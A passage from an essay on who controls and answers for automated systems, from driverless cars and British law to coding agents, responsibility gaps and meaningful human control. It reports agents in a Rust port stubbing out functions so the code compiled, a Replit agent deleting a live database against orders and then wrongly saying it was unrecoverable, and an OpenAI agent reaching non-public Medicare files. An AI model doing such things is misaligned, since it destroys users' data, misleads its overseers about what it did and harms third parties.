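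Remote assistants couldn't have made up for the failure in Tempe, because the software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to send a question and get an answer. Remote assistants can help when a car is stuck or its software detects that it can't interpret the scene. If the software misreads the scene with high confidence at 40 mph, only the software can correct the error in time.

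### From the person in the seat to a licensed company

Vasquez's conviction wouldn't be a sensible model for a driverless taxi, which would have nobody in the driver's seat to charge. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is responsible for a crash.

The Act treats a vehicle as driving autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs a supervisor therefore doesn't qualify, which matches the break between SAE's levels 2 and 3. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without being monitored, and the safety principles that guide this decision must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

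Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and could be the carmaker or the software developer. Some vehicles will still have a person in the driver's seat who may have to take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, she generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light, but she remains responsible for matters like insurance and the condition of the car. If the car signals her to take over, she loses this protection and has a driver's duties again once the time allowed runs out. A licensed operator must oversee journeys without a user-in-charge.

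If the company's cars drive badly, regulators can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but it doesn't simply take over the driver's criminal liability. The company and its senior managers can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. When thousands of cars share a fault, these sanctions are more suitable than prosecuting one driver. But they may satisfy a bereaved family less, because an honest company whose software kills someone might face a fine and no criminal trial.

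A separate, earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian wouldn't have to prove a software defect first, a process that took the family in *Benavides* six years.

The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it is not authorised to do so. This addresses part of the dispute over Tesla. In the American appeal, the victims' side argues that Autopilot's safety was misrepresented to McGee, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

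The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027 and would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Courts have not yet had years of cases to test how responsibility is divided between user and company. The difficult cases will probably concern the seconds around a handover, when each may claim that the other was driving.

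### Six answers at level 2 and at level 4

| | Level 2, with a driver supervising | Level 4, with nobody in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The driver | The passenger picks the destination, and the company decides where its cars may go |
| Who chooses the method? | The driver decides when to use the feature, and the software chooses the steering and braking | The software, sometimes with a suggestion from remote staff |
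| Who carries it out? | The car, and the driver whenever she takes over | The car |
| Who notices trouble? | The driver has to, because the software may miss it | The software has to, although a passenger or remote assistant may notice a slower problem |
| Who can stop it in time? | The driver, if she is watching | In an emergency, only the software |
| Who had to answer afterwards? | In Key Largo, the driver and the carmaker | Usually the company, and in Britain the insurer would pay the victim first |

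A passenger in a Waymo taxi can press a button to request that the car pull over if she feels ill or the car is going the wrong way, but the button wouldn't help if the car failed to recognise someone crossing the road. She has less power to prevent that accident than Vasquez had, so it would be hard to blame her for it.

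## Software agents that carry out open-ended tasks

A driverless taxi can respond to unforeseen situations only by steering, accelerating or braking. A software agent with access to a computer can read files, write programs, send emails and spend money, and may do all of these on one instruction. Its user has to supervise work whose steps she couldn't have described beforehand.

### A model in a loop

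Suppose the joinery firm now takes bookings through a website, and two customers have booked the same fitter for the same morning. The programmer who maintains the site gives an agent the goal of stopping double bookings and checking that the fix works.

The agent is built around a language model, which only reads and produces text. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as searching files, editing a file or running a command. The model produces a short plan and a request to use one tool, perhaps to search for the code that saves bookings. The program carries out this request, known as a tool call, and adds the result to the text. The model then reads all the text so far and produces the next request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

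The search might show that two parts of the site save bookings, one for customers and one for the office manager's phone. The agent changes both and runs a test, which fails because some bookings already overlap. It could report the overlap, or move or delete one of the bookings. Nobody could have listed this choice in advance, because it arose from the result of an earlier step.

Developers build agents to handle many kinds of task without step-by-step instructions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, as a result, nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Testing long sequences also takes far more resources than testing single answers. The paper concludes that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works.

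Although the programmer can't list the agent's actions, she can list its tools and limit what each one can access. An agent that works on a copy of the database can't delete a real booking, whatever it plans. This protection weakens as the tools become more general, because a tool that runs any command can do what would otherwise take thousands of narrower ones.

### Five roles for one programmer

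*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role the user plays. Its example is a research report on the economic effects of AI, but the roles apply equally well to the double bookings.

As an **operator**, the programmer does the work herself and calls on the agent for help. She finds the faulty code, asks the agent what one part does, and accepts or rejects the line it suggests.

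As a **collaborator**, the user shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it, assigning the website to the agent and keeping the phone code for herself because she knows its history. She can take over the agent's part whenever she likes.

A **consultant** has less to do because the agent leads the work. It asks her, for example, whether a fitter may ever have two small jobs in one morning. She can answer, comment and ask for changes, but she may be unable to edit its work directly.

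An **approver** hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires her consent, such as changing the live site. By the time the agent asks her to confirm the finished change, it has already decided on one job per fitter per morning.

An **observer** gets a log of the agent's activity and an emergency off switch. The agent fixes the site and decides how to handle the overlapping bookings.

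The consultant and the approver both answer questions, but the consultant says what the firm wants, while the approver accepts or rejects a choice the agent has already made. A busy approver may accept the new rule without remembering that fitters often do two small jobs before lunch.

The same model could work in all five ways, so Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capability. They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. To find that level, testers would run the agent alone, then give it more and more help until it reached a set score.

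This test partly undoes the separation. A weak agent that can't finish without help could get the same certificate as a strong one whose developers made it ask questions. A buyer would want to know which kind she was getting, because letting the agent work without asking would be much riskier with the weak one.

### What an agent can reach

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts an action. An agent's tools largely determine how much agency it has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Another agent might have dozens of tools but little autonomy, because it asks its user before using any of them.

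Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, divide agency into five levels too. Here they are for the booking site.

| Level of agency | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the text it receives | It explains code that the programmer pastes in |
| 2 | Safe tools, cut off from other systems | It tests a fix on an isolated copy |
| 3 | Outside sources, for reading only | It looks through the live bookings |
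| 4 | Changes that are cheap to undo | It saves a proposed fix for the programmer to publish |
| 5 | Changes that are costly to undo | It cancels a fitting and emails the customer |

Safin and Balta argue that developers can't choose an agent's levels of agency and autonomy independently. The more an agent works alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so the less it should be able to reach. The two concepts are still distinct, just as a driver can vary her speed and her distance from the car in front separately, even though a safe distance depends on the speed. Safin and Balta only sketch how much to reduce agency as autonomy increases, so developers still have to judge that case by case.

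They also observe that whether an action can be undone doesn't depend on who authorised it. An email cancelling a fitting can't be unsent, even if the programmer approved it carefully. She could therefore let the agent read and test freely, and save her attention for the emails. She might also make the agent stop before every email. Or she could let it stop only when it judges that it can't continue reliably. That would save her time, but the agent wouldn't stop when it was confidently wrong.

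### What users approve and interrupt

Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. The company was studying its own product, and its model Claude classified much of the data because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest runs, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

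Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Users behaved differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Runs that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks that experienced users still supervise the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that the user caught the mistake that mattered, and the figures don't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

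Claude Code also stopped on its own, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and less often to get approval for an action (11 per cent).

Anthropic examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent of them, though this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for minimally complex ones (87 per cent). Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

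### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, using Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this caused leaks and crashes. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program runs, but Sumner thought that translating Bun into Rust would take three engineers a year.

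*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. These are also company figures, since Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, Sumner works at Anthropic, and he used one of its unreleased models. He ran about 50 workflows, up to four at a time, each with 16 copies of Claude. One copy wrote code, two or more others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changed code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

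Sumner decided to translate the whole program into Rust at once and to keep its structure so that his team would still recognise it. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that he mostly monitored the output, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disturb each other's unfinished work, so Sumner barred the commands that caused it. Later he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, which means to translate the code into a program that can run. Some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but no longer did its job. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

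The result added just over a million lines, or about 64 for every minute of the 11 days and nights. Sumner says he read a lot of the new code beside the old, but nobody could have studied all of it at that speed. He relied on Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, and he verified that they were running. His team had written these tests in a third language, so they worked on both versions. They were a more independent check than the reviewing copies of Claude, which might have missed the same mistakes as the copies that wrote the code.

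The port introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One made Bun print the name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Sumner counts 128 bugs that the new version fixes. Outside evidence confirms at least that people are using the new version. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

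According to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, others would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests to copy Bun's rewrite. The programmer at the joinery firm may know her code, but she probably doesn't have a million checks. Many tasks outside software have no equivalent of such tests.

### Whether supervision wears people down

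Mitchell and colleagues think that current agents become harder to supervise well the longer people use them. They argue that a user has to pursue her own goal while authorising steps, checking results and anticipating side effects, and that the agent produces text faster than she can read it. After enough requests for permission, she may develop approval fatigue, where she stops paying close attention to what she approves.

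They then apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to programmers, who get out of practice and lose track of the work when they hand the coding to an agent.

Finally, careless approvals could make the agents themselves worse, because developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less careful. Mitchell and her co-authors present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

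They sum up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", but their evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others. One study found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That is directly relevant, as are complaints from programmers who find it tedious to watch an agent, although such reports can't show how common the problem is. Another study found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. But they weren't supervising an agent, and a difference in brain activity doesn't measure lost skill. The fall in detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors supports the argument more directly, despite the doubts about its cause.

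The slogan also combines problems that need different remedies. A programmer who approves carelessly late in the day may be alert again the next morning. A programmer who has lost her skills over a year needs practice, and a trainee who never had them needs to learn the work.

Mitchell and her co-authors propose remedies for each of these problems. Before seeing the agent's fix, the programmer could write down what she thinks caused the double bookings, much as the Swedish radiologists looked at each image before switching on the software's marks. The agent could present related changes together instead of asking about each one. The programmer's employer could plant known errors to see whether she catches them, and give her a break or more training if she doesn't. She could also do some of her work without the agent to stay in practice. Final approval could be left to someone who doesn't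 benefit from a quick launch.

Breaks and planted errors have the advantage that they don't depend on people noticing their own fatigue. But Mitchell and her co-authors admit that measuring how carefully employees review work is a form of surveillance, and that a firm could reuse the results to judge their performance. Users may also dislike systems that slow them down. Some of the proposals are new, and researchers still have to test whether they work for people who supervise agents.

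### The case for fewer approvals

Anthropic argues that requiring approval for each action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Sumner, for example, could hardly have approved each change when the agents were saving up to 695 in an hour. Users instead need to be able to see what the agent is doing and intervene.

Software can take over some of the approvals. Willison accepts that Claude Code's "auto mode" is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of the cases discussed. He worries even more about instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads.

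This reply addresses approval fatigue well, and Mitchell and her co-authors partly agree with it, since they also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. It does less to address the worry about skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests that knowledge of the task still matters. By the company's strictest measure, 15 per cent of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of those with more knowledgeable users. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of the others.

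Expertise here means knowing the task, so an accountant may have it without being able to program. The study doesn't show whether a year of working with an agent adds to that knowledge or weakens it. Sumner learned how Bun works by writing it, but the next person to supervise such a project may have learned mostly by watching agents. Bainbridge predicted that the second generation of plant operators would be in the same position.

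Mitchell and her co-authors also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Adapting will probably be easiest in programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic concedes that the change may be slower in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

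### A deleted database and a health portal

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

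Lemkin had decided what to build and when to stop. The agent chose to delete the data, against his instruction. But Replit had earlier decided to let agents alter an application's live data while still working on the application. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and said Replit would keep development and live databases apart. Separating the databases is a better safeguard than a more strongly worded instruction because it works even when the model doesn't follow instructions.

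The agent caused the loss, but Replit was mainly responsible for preventing it, since the company could have built a safeguard beforehand. Lemkin could be blamed for trusting a new product with data he cared about, though he had given it the right instruction. The agent also produced text admitting its mistake, but this didn't make it accountable, since a program can't compensate anyone or commit to changing the product.

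The second failure affected an organisation that was not part of the agent's task. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI accounted for the incident in statements to parliament.

Lemkin had chosen to use an agent, whereas Medicare, like the couple beside the road in Key Largo, bore a risk that somebody else had taken. A request for approval wouldn't necessarily have protected Medicare, because such requests go to the agent's user, who can accept a risk to her own database but has no right to accept one on behalf of a health insurer. The agent's developer therefore has a duty to limit what the agent can reach, even if its users would allow it more access. How much blame anybody deserves depends on the agent's instructions and what the company already knew about the agent's behaviour.

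### Six answers for the port and the deletion

| | The port of Bun | The deletion at Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | Sumner | Lemkin |
| Who chooses the method? | Sumner chose the approach and the rules, and the agents chose how to translate each piece | The agent, against Lemkin's instruction |
| Who carries it out? | The agents | The agent |
| Who notices trouble? | The tests and the reviewing agents found faults in the code, and Sumner noticed faults in the process | Lemkin, after the data had gone |
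| Who can stop it in time? | Sumner, who could change a workflow and could delay the release | Nobody once the command had run, although Lemkin could restore the data |
| Who had to answer afterwards? | Sumner and his team, who fixed the faults | Replit, to Lemkin and the public |

The split between aim and method in the first column is fairly typical of Claude Code. Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. The study left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, so people's share across all uses of the agent is probably lower. The percentages also give every decision the same weight. The choice to fill a function with an empty stand-in counts as one decision about method, but it could have defeated the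 purpose of the port if Sumner hadn't noticed.

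## How control and responsibility compare across the seven cases

The table below uses one incident or ordinary use from each case, because answers for a whole class of machines would be too vague to compare. Only the missed cancer example is invented.

| Case | Who sets the aim? | Who chooses the method? | Who carries it out? | Who notices trouble? | Who can stop it in time? | Who had to answer afterwards? |
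|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A walk with a white cane | The user | The user | The user | The user | The user | Usually the user |
| A cancer missed after a score of 6 | The screening programme | The programme, the software and the radiologist | The radiologist | The patient, 14 months later | The radiologist | The radiologist, her employer or an insurer, depending on the country |
| The aircraft partition | Airbus | The designers and the program | 3D printers and people | Airbus, during development | Airbus | Nobody, since the wall never went into production in that form |
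| A thermostat on an ordinary evening | The household | The program | The thermostat | Anyone who feels too hot or too cold | Anyone at home | Usually nobody |
| The autopilot on flight 447 | Air France and the crew | The crew and the autopilot, then the pilot flying | The autopilot, then the pilot flying | The computers and one co-pilot, in part | Either co-pilot, in the first minute | Air France and Airbus |
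| The test car in Tempe | Uber | The software | The car | The software, too late | Vasquez, if she had been watching | Vasquez in a criminal court, and Uber in a settlement |
| The agent that deleted Lemkin's database | Lemkin | The agent | The agent | Lemkin, afterwards | Nobody | Replit |

### Where people still decide

As machines do more of a task, people tend to make more of their decisions beforehand. They decide what the machine should aim for, what it may access or change, and when it must stop and ask. During the task, they mostly decide about exceptions. A cane user makes her decisions while she walks, but the owner of a learning thermostat made most of hers the week before, when she turned the dial. Jarred Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules before his agents rewrote half a million lines of code.

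Mammography doesn't follow this pattern, because a radiologist still read every image and decided whom to recall, even though the Swedish software could rank an image without help. The guide dog case reverses the pattern, since the user gives the ordinary directions and the dog deals with the exception at the kerb. On flight 447, the pilots had to take back the whole task when the exception occurred, including hand-flying that they had never practised at that height.

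The stakes don't explain these differences. A mistake can kill both in mammography, where a person makes the final decision, and in a driverless taxi, where the passenger chooses little more than the destination.

The number of people who decide also grows, from one cane user to the engineers, managers and regulators behind the Tempe car. But most of them decide beforehand, and the number who can act at the moment of danger often falls. Uber went from two people in each test car to one, and the Swedish trial used one reader instead of two for most women. The port of Bun is a stronger exception to the growth in the number of people who decide, because one engineer directed work that he thought would otherwise take three engineers a year. But he still relied on tests his team had written and a model other people had trained.

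The time a person has to step in depends on how fast the harm arrives and whether somebody can undo it, so it does not always shrink as machines gain independence. It does shrink from the partition to the Tempe car. Airbus had years, a thermostat's owner usually has hours, the pilots had less than a minute, and an attentive driver in Vasquez's seat would have had two to four seconds. The other cases do not follow this pattern. A cane user who hears a car at the kerb may have only a second, although she controls everything. Sumner could watch his agents for 11 days and hold back the release if he disliked the result, but Lemkin, with much the same kind of machine, had no time to prevent the deletion. A designer can often slow the harm and make it easier to undo without making the machine less autonomous, as Replit did by separating its databases.

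### The argument for a responsibility gap

If control is spread over so many people and moments, there may be some harms over which nobody had enough control to be responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic argument that such harms exist. He starts with ordinary machines, which come with a manual that tells the user what the machine will do. By using the machine as the manual describes, the user takes over control from the maker and accepts responsibility. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

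A machine that keeps learning while people use it has no reliable manual. Matthias's example is a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. Idle lifts should wait at one floor during a week-long conference there, but not afterwards. The program learns this by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted this particular wait.

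In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. This requires her to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do in a given situation.
3. Someone who can't predict what a machine will do doesn't have enough control over it.
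4. The machine can't bear the responsibility itself.
5. So for some of the harm these machines cause, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias hardly discusses the fourth premise, but the conclusion needs it. He argues that people can't avoid the conclusion by supervising such machines, because the machine may be faster or better informed than they are, or nobody qualified may be available. He also thinks society won't avoid it by giving the machines up, since fixed programs can't handle tasks as changeable as traffic control or medical diagnosis.

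The learning thermostat fits the second premise best. Nest's engineers could not have predicted that one man's house would stay too cold because his daughter had come to visit, but they could easily have predicted that some owners would have visitors, and could have given them a way to mark a change as temporary. The owner could also turn the dial. The third premise therefore looks doubtful, at least for familiar kinds of harm.

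It looks more doubtful in Tempe. Uber's software behaved roughly as one would expect from its design, and the company knew that pedestrians crossed the road outside crosswalks. The mismatch between control and responsibility also doesn't depend on learning. Flight 447's computers learned nothing during the flight, and the pilots still lost control. Lemkin's agent is closer to what Matthias had in mind, although today's language models mostly don't change their internal settings during use. Their behaviour is hard to predict because each step depends on the result of the previous one. But people can foresee that an agent with access to live data might damage it, even if they can't predict that the agent will delete a particular database.

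A landlord who ignores a loose stair is to blame when a tenant falls and breaks a leg, even though he couldn't know who would fall or when, because he controlled the risk. Matthias considers this kind of general knowledge but says it can't settle who is responsible, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't err. He allows that the maker might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it is the main one in most of the seven cases.

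The case of the cancer with a score of 6 is harder to dismiss. Suppose the radiologist read the image carefully, the programme had good evidence for using one reader, and the software's error fell within its known error rate, so nobody ignored a known danger. Matthias gives a similar example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its programmers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers, and he thinks nobody can justly blame them for a false alarm.

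### Whether anything is missing

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame, then nobody is escaping blame they deserve, so there is still no gap and it was a mistake to want a culprit.

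This seems right about the missed cancer. Radiologists missed cancers before they had software, and people didn't conclude that every such miss left a gap in moral responsibility. *Find the Gap* makes the related argument that people routinely lack full knowledge of and control over what they do. If that were enough to remove responsibility, it would be hard to make sense of holding anyone responsible for anything.

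Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that either a harm is blameless or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They think we should worry instead about machines whose risks are higher than is morally acceptable. This describes the Tempe case well, because Uber had made the car too dangerous for its situation, and we can say so before deciding whom to blame.

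According to Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps may arise but says that "we need not be too concerned about them". If somebody was careless or malicious, that person is to blame, however autonomous the machine was. Gaps can therefore appear only where everyone behaved properly, which makes them rarer and less alarming.

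Champagne thinks this position contradicts itself. He argues that responsibility is good because blame discourages people from causing harm, so a lack of it must be bad. He compares a responsibility gap that worries nobody to a calamity that bothers nobody. But the comparison doesn't prove a contradiction, because something can be regrettable and still not worth what it would take to remove it. Königs only needs to claim that gaps are a small problem.

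Champagne's better objection is that Königs asks engineers to foresee and limit what an autonomous machine does, which they can't do if it is truly autonomous. But Champagne means autonomy in a strict sense close to free will, and he says nobody has built such a robot yet. None of the seven machines is close to having that kind of autonomy. His worry about incentives applies even without free will, since a company that nobody can blame may take less care. A law that makes the company pay damages regardless of fault would address much of that worry.

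### Four gaps, and some that may be welcome

A woman whose cancer went unnoticed may accept that nobody was to blame and still want to know why her image got a score of 6. If no one can tell her, there is still a gap in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is a set of problems and that Matthias described only one of them.

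They call his problem the culpability gap, in which nobody can rightly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to those affected what they did and why, as when a radiologist can't say what the software detected. A public accountability gap arises when officials can't give the public such an explanation. An active responsibility gap arises before any accident, when the people who ought to prevent harm don't know it's their job, can't do it, or don't care enough to do it.

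Separating these gaps makes Tigard's dilemma less decisive, because it deals only with blame. Uber's test division had no safety department. This was already a failure of active responsibility before Herzberg stepped into the road, and it would have been one even if the car had never hit anyone. The remedies differ as well. The woman would need both money for her treatment and an explanation of her score, and neither could replace the other.

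Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, whereas most people in this debate want to close them or show that they don't exist. In a tragic choice, every option means neglecting something important, as when two patients need the last bed in intensive care. People who make such choices can be troubled by them for years. If a machine chose instead, nobody would have to bear that burden, provided that everyone accepted that nobody was to blame.

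There is something humane about Danaher's gap, because it can relieve someone of a particular choice. But somebody still has to write the machine's rule and is responsible for it. Xcel's thermostat lock is a mild example, since the power shortage meant that some households would be hot. A program that picked the houses at random might spare an employee from choosing between neighbours, but the company would still be responsible if it had forgotten to exempt people for whom heat is dangerous.

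### Blame for the nearest person

When people can't easily see who controlled a machine, they may blame someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails.

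One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a mistake with the pumps, but the headline left out the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated a recurring fault for weeks.

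Elish finds the same tendency in aviation rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and this wording has stayed the same for decades while autopilots have taken over more of the flying. An autopilot also counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a failed handover, like the one over the Atlantic, counts as the pilot's failure alone.

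Not every accident turns the operator into a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could not see the fault, and that by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. People seem more likely to blame the operator when they hear about an accident soon after it happens and she appears to have been able to intervene.

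Courts can assign responsibility differently from early news reports. American coverage in 2012 concentrated on the pilots of flight 447, but the Paris appeal court convicted the companies in 2026. This doesn't refute Elish, who writes about perceived blame rather than legal liability. In Tempe, the early perception of blame matched the legal outcome. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the backup driver, Vasquez, who became the only one to face charges.

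Still, Vasquez fits the concept less neatly than the reactor operators do. She had a clear view of the road and could probably have prevented the death by watching it, so she deserved some of the blame. The concept is more useful here for explaining what happened to Uber's share. Elish's term can suggest that the person in the crumple zone did nothing wrong, but it should also cover operators who made a real mistake, because they are the easiest to blame for everyone else's mistakes as well.

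### Control as tracking and tracing

Philosophers have also tried to say what kind of control a person needs to be fairly held responsible. One answer is "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains both.

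**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but not the humidity. Similarly, someone who changes jobs whenever another one pays more is tracking money, even if he gives other reasons for moving.

**Tracing** requires at least one person who designed the system or deals with it to understand its capabilities, its possible effects and its moral significance, including her own responsibility for it.

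Neither condition requires a person to steer, so a driverless car could meet both, and a car with someone in the driver's seat could still fail both. This is an advantage over counting how many steps a person approves.

The learning thermostat fails the tracking condition in the case of the pregnant daughter because it responded to the dial and not to the reason for turning it. A chilly living room has little moral importance, but Xcel's lock could have had more, because the locked thermostats did not respond to the reasons of anyone indoors, such as an illness that makes heat dangerous. They did track a good reason, the need to keep the grid running. Applying the condition therefore requires asking whose reasons the system tracks, and the condition alone doesn't determine whose should take priority.

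In the thermostat case, an engineer at the manufacturer and the father together have the knowledge that tracing requires, but perhaps neither has all of it. The engineer knows how the program learns but has never heard of the daughter, while the father knows about her but may not know how a schedule forms. If the thermostat had displayed "I have lowered the temperature for every evening from now on", the father would have had most of the knowledge he was missing.

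In Tempe, the most important reason for the car to slow down was that a person was walking into its path. The sensors detected her early enough, but the car didn't respond to that reason until it was too late. The one-second delay before hard braking did track a reason, which was to avoid braking violently for a false alarm, but it put that reason ahead of her life for a critical second.

Vasquez knew her duty but received no warning while the software delayed braking. The engineers knew about the delay, though it isn't clear that any of them felt responsible for the job it left to her. If tracing succeeds anywhere in this case, it leads to people at Uber, but prosecutors charged Vasquez. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match both her ability and her authority to control the system. Vasquez could brake, but she had no authority to put the second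 operator back in the car.

They admit that critics find meaningful human control ill-defined and of little help to engineers, so they look for more practical properties. One is a definition of where a machine ought to operate as well as where it can. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, but ought not to. Similarly, Uber's car could drive that road at night. Such a definition would have made somebody ask whether it should, given how it handled pedestrians, though it couldn't have guaranteed a sensible answer.

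### Delegating without spelling it out

So far, the question has been whether people have enough control to be responsible. They may also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible for something they fully intend. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked participants to report the result of a die roll and paid them more for higher numbers. Some reported it themselves, and others had a machine report for them. These participants instructed the machine in one of three ways:

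| How the participant gave the instruction | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No machine, the participant reported the roll | About 95% |
| Rules that said what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Examples, from which the participant chose a more or less honest set to train the machine | About half |
| A broad goal, set on a dial between accuracy and profit | 12 to 16% |

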